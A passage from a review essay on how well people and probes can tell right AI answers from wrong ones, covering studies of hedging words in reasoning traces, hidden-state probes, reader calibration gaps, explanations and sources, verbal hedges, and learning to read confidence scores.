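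Assuming that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong also makes the wording seem more useful than it is. After CoRA training, Qwen2.5 answered 76% of the MathQA questions correctly, so a user who accepted every answer would make the correct decision 76% of the time. Using the wording as well as possible would raise that only to about 78%.

### Hesitation in reasoning traces

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, producing a written reasoning trace that gives readers more to judge the answer by. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 responses per question from several of these models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. They compared right and wrong responses to the same question, so the question's difficulty could not explain the differences they found.

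Wang and colleagues found that wrong responses contained more hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "might", and more of what they call thinking words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". This held after adjusting for length in the two models whose word counts they report. Shorter responses were also more often right, especially on the hardest problems. General-purpose models, which had no special training in reasoning, mostly showed no such relation. Wang and colleagues think wrong responses are longer because they contain circular reasoning and failed attempts at self-correction.

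These words therefore work somewhat like hesitation in a person, unlike the "um" that designers add to a voice assistant, but it is harder to say how well they work. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on them and report F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. F1 combines the share of responses the classifier calls correct that really are correct with the share of all correct responses that it finds. Unlike the AUROC, it depends heavily on the share of responses that are correct. If 76% of them were correct, a classifier that called every response correct would also score 0.86.

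A user would also struggle to apply the finding about length. She normally sees one response, not 100, and doesn't know how long a good response to her question would be. The product may show only a summary of the trace, or none of it.

In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) examined whether the words associated with a model's confidence are also associated with correctness. They took traces from nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, appended "So, the answer is" to each trace, and recorded the probability the model then gave to its chosen option. One regression predicted this confidence from the words and phrases in the trace, and another predicted whether the answer was right.

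Most of the phrases with the strongest links to model confidence had no weight in the regression on accuracy. In a DeepSeek model based on Llama, "wait" went with higher confidence, although it is one of the words that Wang and colleagues found more often in wrong responses from a similar model. However, "perhaps" went with both lower confidence and lower accuracy in the same DeepSeek model, as did "alternatively" in Nvidia's Nemotron. A weight of zero is only weak evidence that a phrase is uninformative, because regressions of this kind can drop phrases with small effects.

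The same phrase often accompanied high confidence in one model and low confidence in another, so a reader who had learned one model's habits could misread another. The phrases may not cause the confidence. When Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, calibration improved in most of them, but it often improved when the models were told to use those phrases too. Qwen3's calibration error fell from 0.198 to 0.166 when it was told to avoid the phrases and to 0.167 when it was told to use them.

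### Cues the user does not see

Information about correctness may exist even if the wording doesn't show it. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it might write next, and the tokens it writes could have lower probabilities when it is about to make a mistake. If it answers the same question several times, the answers may agree or conflict. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next.

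*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these cues on 200 mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen2.5 3B. The AUROC was 0.67 for the confidence the model stated when asked, 0.68 for the probability of the text it had written, 0.82 for agreement among five samples, and 0.95 for a probe. A person would have found the stated confidence hard to use, because it averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones.

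The probe's score of 0.95 is unusually high. The same method gave 0.74 for the 7B version of Qwen2.5, 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.80 in an analysis of 89 answers from the 3B model itself.

The probability a model assigns to its chosen option can be a very poor cue once the model has written out its reasoning. In experiments by Ozaki and colleagues, the AUROC of this probability ranged from 0.50 to 0.73 across nine models, with a median of 0.56, about as uninformative as the wording of the medical answers. This may be because a model that has just written an argument for an option will give that option a high probability whether or not the argument is sound. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, Gemma 2 answered 52% of the medical questions correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 47 percentage points. Since it was overconfident, its average confidence must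 have been close to 99%.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published AUROCs for confidence signals on factual questions and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how much they vary, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Confidence signals reached at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. These models are old, but Yona and colleagues argue that newer models make fewer factual errors mainly because they know more facts, and that they have improved much less at telling what they know from what they don't. Yona and colleagues conjecture that this ability is inherently difficult to improve.

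They also simulated how well a developer could use such a confidence signal to make a system decline questions it would get wrong. The simulated model is well calibrated and answers 25% of questions wrongly, and its signal has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut errors to 5%, it must withhold 52% of its valid answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still withholds about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only from about 0.95.

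The bell-curve model reproduces the 52% if the 5% error rate is a share of all questions asked. Of 1,000 questions, the unrestricted system gets 750 right and 250 wrong. The cautious one withholds 200 of the wrong answers and 390 (52%) of the right ones, which leaves 360 right and 50 wrong. So about 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. To reduce that share to 5%, it would have to withhold about 94% of the right answers, though this figure depends heavily on the shape of the curves' tails.

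A user can check one of these hidden cues by asking the system the same question in several fresh conversations and seeing whether the answers agree, a habit suggested by Magnus's experience with the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. At an AUROC of 0.79, she would correctly judge whether an answer was right up to 72% of the time if right and wrong answers were equally common. The method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

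Yona and colleagues would rather have the model word its answers to match its internal uncertainty than leave users to work out that uncertainty themselves. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. However, the model would still sound confident when it consistently gave the same wrong answer.

### Whether the missing information is hidden or absent

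When wording is a poor guide to correctness, the model's hidden states may still contain information about correctness that is missing from the text, or they may contain none. If the information is there, a developer could display it. Researchers can check by predicting the correctness of the same answers twice, once from the text alone and once from the hidden states.

Yuan and colleagues compared a text classifier with a probe of the model's hidden states, using the first step of the model's mathematical reasoning. The classifier scored 0.59 and the probe 0.79, and they conclude that the model's text conceals information present in its hidden states. But the sample was small, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.84 for the probe, and the text classifier used only word frequencies. A person reading the same step might notice that it sets up the wrong equation, which a word count would miss.

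In Kirin, a model that runs the same layers several times for each token solved synthetic logic puzzles. The probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, and scored 0.758 at predicting correctness, against 0.515 for the token probabilities. A language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. Much of the information was therefore in the text, though not in a form that a simple count would detect.

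The probe could predict correctness from the hidden states partly because some questions were harder than others. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, token probabilities combined with a few facts about the question predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did. But difficulty did not explain everything. When Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

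The largest of these comparisons showed only a small advantage for hidden states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used 144,000 traces from each of two sizes of Qwen3, mostly on hard mathematics problems. A classifier using eleven features of the complete trace, including backtracking sentences and the position of the final answer, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, while a hidden-state probe scored 0.81 for both. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for counting it as real use of the hidden states.

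The probe was also weakest where a warning would matter most, on problems the model seemed unable to solve. For the larger model, it rated 80% of wrong answers to these problems as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% when another attempt could have succeeded. Subhnil and colleagues therefore give little reason to think that displaying a model's internal states would expose most errors in mathematics.

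In the small models examined in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than features of the question's text did, which is within the noise. They were 7 points better at predicting whether a model would decline a question or make something up. The paper offers an explanation for these results. The model itself produces a refusal, so its hidden states must contain the basis for it, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent that. Probes of hidden states can also do worse than simpler measures. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that confidence computed from a model's output detected made-up answers better than probes did in every model it tested above 410 million parameters.

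If a model had private knowledge of its own reliability, its hidden states should predict its errors better than another model's hidden states do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size, using hidden states recorded after each model had read only the question. Overall, a model's own states had little or no advantage, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Where the models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 predicted each other's errors about as well as their own when they saw only the question. When they also saw the answer, the stronger model predicted better. A user who wants to be warned of likely errors may therefore gain more from a stronger second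 model than from access to the first one's internals.

In mathematics, then, a long enough trace contains most of the information about correctness that the hidden states do. The tenant's question is different, because a short factual reply has no such trace. The signals that Yona and colleagues collected for factual questions reached 0.70 to 0.85, while the wording of the medical and science answers averaged 0.55. This gap suggests that the wording of factual answers leaves out some of the model's information about correctness, but the figures come from different models and questions. Confirming it would require comparing wording and confidence on the same factual answers, preferably from current commercial systems. Most of these studies used small open-weight models, because outsiders cannot read the hidden states of commercial ones.

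## What readers infer from ordinary AI answers

In the use test, researchers show people ordinary AI answers, ask how likely each one is to be right, and compare the estimates with whether the answers were right.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared how well readers and the models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the models it tested are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words.

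The researchers first measured each model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the probability of the letter it chose. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". They then chose about 350 questions per model, spread across high and low confidence. The models answered 50% to 63% of these correctly.

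In the first experiment, 122 Americans recruited online each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and an explanation. They estimated the probability that the answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence. Few could judge the content for themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

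Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between readers' and models' calibration the calibration gap, and the difference between their AUROCs the discrimination gap. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into bands by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If readers are about 90% confident in a band of answers and 60% of them are right, that band has an error of about 0.30. The columns for matched wording come from the second experiment, described below.

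| | Calibration error: model | Readers | Readers, matched wording | AUROC: model | Readers | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy. Under the bell-curve assumptions from the first section, the readers' AUROCs correspond to 56% or 57% correct decisions at even odds, and the models' AUROCs correspond to between 68% and 71%. The readers of GPT-4o mini's answers were almost as well calibrated as the model, but no better than the other readers at telling which answers were wrong.

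These figures don't show that the readers overlooked anything, because the explanations may have been as uninformative as the wording of the medical and science answers that Xiong and colleagues studied. If so, an AUROC of 0.59 is about as good as a reader without subject knowledge could manage. Finding out would require training a classifier on the same explanations.

The researchers' prompt may also have removed signs of doubt from the explanations. It told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it writes whatever makes that answer look likely, much as people come to think better of an option after choosing it.

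### Answer length and expressed doubt

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three levels of certainty (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths (long, short or a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]"). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The researchers balanced the versions across questions, so neither length nor expressed certainty was related to whether the answer was right.

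Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging them. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The researchers had deliberately made length uninformative about accuracy. In ordinary use, longer answers could even be less reliable, since Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models' shorter responses were more often right. The habit isn't specific to AI. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the extra length added nothing.

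The certainty an answer expressed strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure" with all three models. To estimate the effect of matching a model's wording to its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" where the model's confidence was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" above that. Readers were better calibrated in these judgments, and their AUROCs rose enough to close between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap.

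The researchers chose these thresholds to give good results on the same data, which exaggerates the improvement. But that doesn't explain all of it, because the average AUROC for GPT-3.5 over all the thresholds they tried was still 0.649. They also found similar gains with another 81 participants when the models rewrote the default explanations to sound more sure or less sure.

More seriously, asking a model to express doubt sometimes changed its reasoning too. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity. In its short "not sure" explanation, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and then named another option as correct. A reader could have doubted that answer because of the contradiction, without giving any weight to "not sure".

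Matched wording did not improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. A person can know that an answer is probably wrong without knowing which answer is right. That knowledge would still help the tenant, because she could look up the deadline elsewhere.

### Readers of newer models

Later experiments give little sign that readers find newer models easier to judge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the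 trace, an explanation defending the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

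Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for traces don't fit that conclusion well. With a trace, participants accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones, and they judged as accurately as participants who saw two-sided explanations. With 25 people in each group, every accuracy figure is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the ranking of the formats could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that people found these answers hard to judge in any format.

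People's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats, after inserting a single error into some of the solutions. Participants preferred solutions that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also mistook correct solutions for wrong ones more often in the preferred formats, and some participants trusted solutions in those formats highly and had little wish to check them.

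An explanation can also make people feel that they understand a model better than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. But explanations don't always have this effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident in their decisions whether they saw one of two kinds of explanation or none. They were about a tenth of a point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's advice was right.

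### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In the first study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right, and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong.

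Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or telling it that it was wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Checking sources helped more. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board until they learned from a source that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

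The participants said they judged answers by the explanations, sources and contradictions in them, so Kim and colleagues tested these features in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Some responses included an explanation, some included three links to sources, some included both, and some included neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

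| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The changes from this baseline are therefore more informative than the percentages. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped participants tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.

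Sources seem to have helped mainly because some people opened them, though 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with.

The presence of links was a much worse guide. Participants rated a wrong answer without an explanation as better justified when it came with links (3.90 out of 7, versus 2.81 without links). These links were real and relevant. Invented or irrelevant links would presumably also have made wrong answers look better, without giving anyone a way to find the error.

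Contradictions were the clearest sign of error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the twelve for right answers did. One of the three, from Theta, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not.

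Every explanation that contradicted itself was wrong, but only a quarter of the wrong explanations did so. As a cue, self-contradiction had an AUROC of 0.625 on these 24 explanations. Most participants also accepted the contradictory answers, although the responses were short and needed no specialist knowledge. The comparison is limited because the contradictions arose on particular questions that may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct, and it may contradict itself more often when defending a wrong answer it was given than when making its own mistakes.

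### Habits carried over from judging people

The clearest evidence of a learned AI cue would be experienced users giving a feature a different weight in a chatbot's answer than in a person's, similar to what the neonatal nurses learned. None of these experiments shows this, but they do not rule it out either, because they had no human adviser for comparison and did not follow users as they gained experience.

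Readers mostly seem to have treated the AI as they would a person. They trusted longer answers and answers with reasons. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found even explanations with little content compelling. Readers also took "I am not sure" to mean what it would mean from a person, which would help them if the model's wording matched its confidence. They couldn't have learned this habit during the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, because the wording there had no relation to correctness.

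People can become more likely to follow an AI's advice when it seems to understand them, even if the advice is wrong. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) had 462 working adults make six judgments comparing populations. After each judgment, an AI recommended the option the participant had not chosen, so its advice was right exactly when the participant had been wrong. For half the participants, the AI also acknowledged their perspective and called their first choice understandable. This raised the odds that they would switch to the AI's option by about 80% when it was right and 51% when it was wrong, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The sympathetic messages were also somewhat more elaborate, so sympathy may not explain the whole effect.

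Noticing contradictions is probably an old habit too, since people distrust a witness whose story doesn't hold together. The best candidate for a cue learned from AI is a change of answer when the user asks again. ChatGPT told one of Kim's participants that Tesla's first car dated from 2008, then later said 2006. The participant checked the facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. Other participants became more confident when ChatGPT repeated itself, although repetition had misled the lawyer in Magnus's example. The participants' reports don't show whether they had learned to judge answers this way from using chatbots.

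### Why verbal hedges are hard to use

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews why letting models say "I am not sure" more often is harder than it sounds, even if readers already respond sensibly to the phrase.

People differ in what they mean by words such as "possible". In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, speakers and listeners used it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on the subject. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when a doctor is talking about deafness than about insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. Speakers may also hedge for reasons other than doubt, such as politeness to a boss.

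These differences among readers harm calibration more than discrimination. Suppose one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 85%. They can't both be well calibrated, but they can tell right answers from wrong ones equally well if both rank "probably" above "possibly" and the model uses the two words consistently. Steyvers and colleagues made the ranking easy by using only three phrases, all built on the word "sure". Readers would find it harder to rank the hedges of a system that used the full range available in English.

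Inconsistency in the model is worse because it makes the ranking unreliable. Individual people tend to use the same expressions for similar degrees of confidence, so someone who knows a colleague well can learn how confident she is when she says "probably". Ulmer and colleagues found much less consistency in six commercial models. They asked each model the same 250 trivia questions while it played different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In the neutral setting, most models expressed their uncertainty in words or in numbers, or not at all. When the role involved a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers.

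The roles also affected whether the hedges were informative. Ulmer and colleagues scored each model on a scale from −1 to 1. A model scored 1 if it used confident phrases only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, and −1 if it did the reverse. Scores across models and settings covered the whole range, so a reader who had learned to trust a model's hedges in one setting could be misled by them in another.

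Ulmer and colleagues trace part of the problem to the text that models learn from. Different kinds of writing tend to use different expressions of certainty. "100%" is especially common in newspapers, which often quote people as being completely sure. Hedges and confident phrases that were more frequent in the texts they examined also tended to be more frequent in the models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. This evidence is indirect, because the developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, but it suggests that a model may write "likely" partly because the word is common in writing on that topic, even if the model's own probabilities are no lower than usual.

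AI answers often contain no hedges. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge had been on a wrong answer, they would have marked only one wrong answer in nine, with an AUROC of 0.56.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number avoids the vagueness of words, but the number may be no more informative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. This task is narrow and unusual, but *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 broader questions to 15 models, found that newer models were not always better calibrated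 than older ones.

### Missing cues and misused cues

Readers who saw matched wording became better at separating right answers from wrong ones without any training or feedback. Much of the original gap therefore arose because readers lacked information they were able to use. Practice might teach them to give less weight to length or the presence of links, but it could not supply the missing information. An experimenter who gave readers more practice with the default explanations and found no improvement could wrongly conclude that people can't learn to judge AI.

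## Learning to read an AI's confidence score

A developer could supply some of the missing information by showing a confidence score beside each answer. Models are often overconfident, so users might still have to work out what the score means. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn this from experience.

Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials online in about nine minutes. In each trial, participants watched an animation of coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was correct and immediately found out whether they were right. They earned one cent for each correct judgment.

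Watching the dots did not help, because there were equal numbers of each colour. The simulated AI was right half the time, so participants who accepted every answer would also have been right half the time. To do better, they had to learn how its confidence score was related to correctness.

This relation differed between four groups. In the standard group, right answers had high scores and wrong answers had low ones. In the overconfident group, all the scores were shifted upwards, and in the underconfident group, they were all shifted downwards. In the reversed group, right answers had the low scores. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the simple rule of accepting any answer with a score above 50%.

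| | Median score, right answers | Median score, wrong answers | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Last ten trials | Accuracy of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% | 98% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% | 75% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% | 75% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% | 2% |

Participants in the standard group could have been right almost every time by taking the score at face value, but they started at 62% accuracy. Much of their improvement therefore came from learning to rely on the score. The overconfident and underconfident groups learned more than this. They ended well above the 75% accuracy they would have reached by taking the score at face value, so many of them must have moved their confidence threshold towards the best one, about 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one.

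Participants also got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just becoming warier. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten, when they still accepted 92% of its right answers.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. By this measure, 44% of the reversed group did not learn, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. The true share of non-learners may be slightly higher, because someone who was guessing would score above 60% about one time in eight.

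### How the learning model works

Li and Steyvers fitted a model to these judgments that describes how a person's reading of the score changes after each answer. The model uses log odds. The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. If c is the score on the screen and v is the probability that the person thinks the answer is right, then

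log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

The intercept b is her baseline trust, which raises or lowers v at every score. The slope w is her confidence sensitivity, or how much difference the score makes to her. Someone who takes the score at face value has a b of 0 and a w of 1. Someone who ignores it has a w of 0, and someone who treats high scores as a bad sign has a negative w.

After each answer, she compares what she expected with what happened. Let g be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Her prediction error is g − v, and she updates both numbers in proportion to it:

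new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c/(1 − c))

The learning rates α and β lie between 0 and 1, and each can differ between right and wrong answers. Psychologists call this a Rescorla–Wagner rule and have long used such rules to describe how animals and people learn from rewards.

Suppose a participant with the overconfident AI sees a score of 90% on her first trial. Li and Steyvers estimate that people started with an average baseline trust (b) of 0.60 and an average sensitivity (w) of 0.69. Her log odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2, or about 2.1, so she thinks the answer has an 89% chance of being right. The answer is wrong, so her prediction error is −0.89. For wrong answers in this group, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Her b falls by 0.46 × 0.89 to 0.19, and her w falls by 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.2 to 0.59. She would now give another answer marked 90%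 an 82% chance of being right. Her estimate for an answer marked 50% falls further, from 65% to 55%. After one confident error, she trusts the AI less in general but still thinks answers with higher scores are more likely to be right.

In the model, the difference between learners and non-learners in the reversed group comes mainly from how quickly they changed their confidence sensitivity. After wrong answers, this learning rate was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. At a rate of 0.50, the same confident error would lower w from 0.69 to −0.29, and she would already treat high scores as a bad sign. At a rate of 0.015, w would fall only to 0.66. Over 50 trials, the non-learners' average w fell to 0.01. They had stopped trusting high scores but had not learned to trust low ones, so they were ignoring an almost perfect cue.

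The other groups also gave the score less weight than it deserved. Given how the researchers generated the scores, the correct w was 8, but participants reached between 2.7 and 2.9. However, the model assumes that a person who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right accepts it 80% of the time, even though always accepting it would earn more. A low w may therefore reflect inconsistent choices as well as a mistaken belief about how informative the score was.

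### How much feedback a weaker cue would need

The confidence score in this experiment separated right from wrong answers better than any of the real cues in the earlier sections. On the log-odds scale, the average scores for right and wrong answers were four standard deviations apart, so d′ was 4 and the AUROC was about 0.998. The AUROC was 0.70 to 0.85 for most confidence signals and 0.55 for the wording of medical and science answers.

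A standard power calculation gives a rough idea of how much feedback a weaker cue would need. Suppose a user writes down a cue's value for every answer and later finds out which answers were right. She then tests whether the cue's average value differs between right and wrong answers. Her test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one. If p is the share of answers that are right, she needs about

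N = 7.85 / (p × (1 − p) × d′²)

answers with feedback. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula is inaccurate for very small samples, so the table below adjusts the smaller figures upwards.

| AUROC | d′ | Answers needed if half are right | Answers needed if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 4.00 | 6 | 10 |
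| 0.80 | 1.19 | 24 | 65 |
| 0.74 | 0.91 | 40 | 105 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 1,000 | 2,800 |

These figures are only an illustration. They assume bell curves of equal spread and a user who knows in advance which cue to watch and remembers every score and outcome. Real users would usually need more answers, especially if they had to find the cue among many others, though they could need fewer if they already had a correct hunch about it. After noticing that a cue is related to correctness, they would still have to learn how much weight to give it.

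Even so, the differences between the rows are so large that they probably matter more than these assumptions. A user who checked ten answers a week would need about two years to notice a cue with an AUROC of 0.55, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Even if she did notice it, the cue would barely improve her decisions. A score with an AUROC of 0.80 is much more promising, because she might notice it after checking only a few dozen answers.

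### Scores that compete with the user's own judgment

When people also have their own opinion, they may learn more slowly than the calculation suggests. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), participants estimated which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. In the first experiment, 46 people did this 54 times with each of seven advisers.

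Two of the advisers differed only in how informative their confidence was. Both were as accurate as the participant and as confident on average. One adviser's confidence correlated at about 0.7 with whether its estimate was accurate (an AUROC of roughly 0.92 under the bell-curve assumptions), while the other's was uninformative. By the power calculation, about a dozen trials should be enough to notice that the first adviser's confidence is informative. After 54 trials, participants estimated how confident each adviser had been when right and when wrong, and their estimates for the two advisers did not differ significantly.

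Their behaviour was somewhat better than their estimates. They gave more weight to an adviser's confidence when it was more informative, but they adjusted too little. Advice from the adviser whose confidence was informative raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points, but a statistical model that made the best use of the same information would have gained another 8.

Participants also favoured advisers with higher average confidence, even when those advisers were no more accurate. They partly corrected for this, as the overconfident group did in the experiment by Li and Steyvers, but not enough. They also gave their own estimates too much weight, moving an average of 36% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when they should have gone about halfway, since the advisers were about as accurate as they were.

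In a second experiment, 43 other people saw a description of each adviser before they started, including a graph of its confidence when right and when wrong. These participants could tell the advisers apart, but overall they used the advice no better. Karelaia and Hogarth, by contrast, found larger improvements in studies that told people how the cues were related to the truth. One possible reason is that the researchers explained how to read the graph but not how to act on it. An instruction such as "follow this adviser whenever it is more than 80% confident" might have worked better.

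*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes several ways feedback can fail. It may leave a person's belief about an AI unchanged, change it too little, or change it without changing how much she relies on the AI. The participants who saw the descriptions seem to have had the last problem. They knew which adviser's confidence to take seriously but still gave it too little weight.

### Noticing that a score is too high

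Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked participants whether an AI was overconfident. People guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

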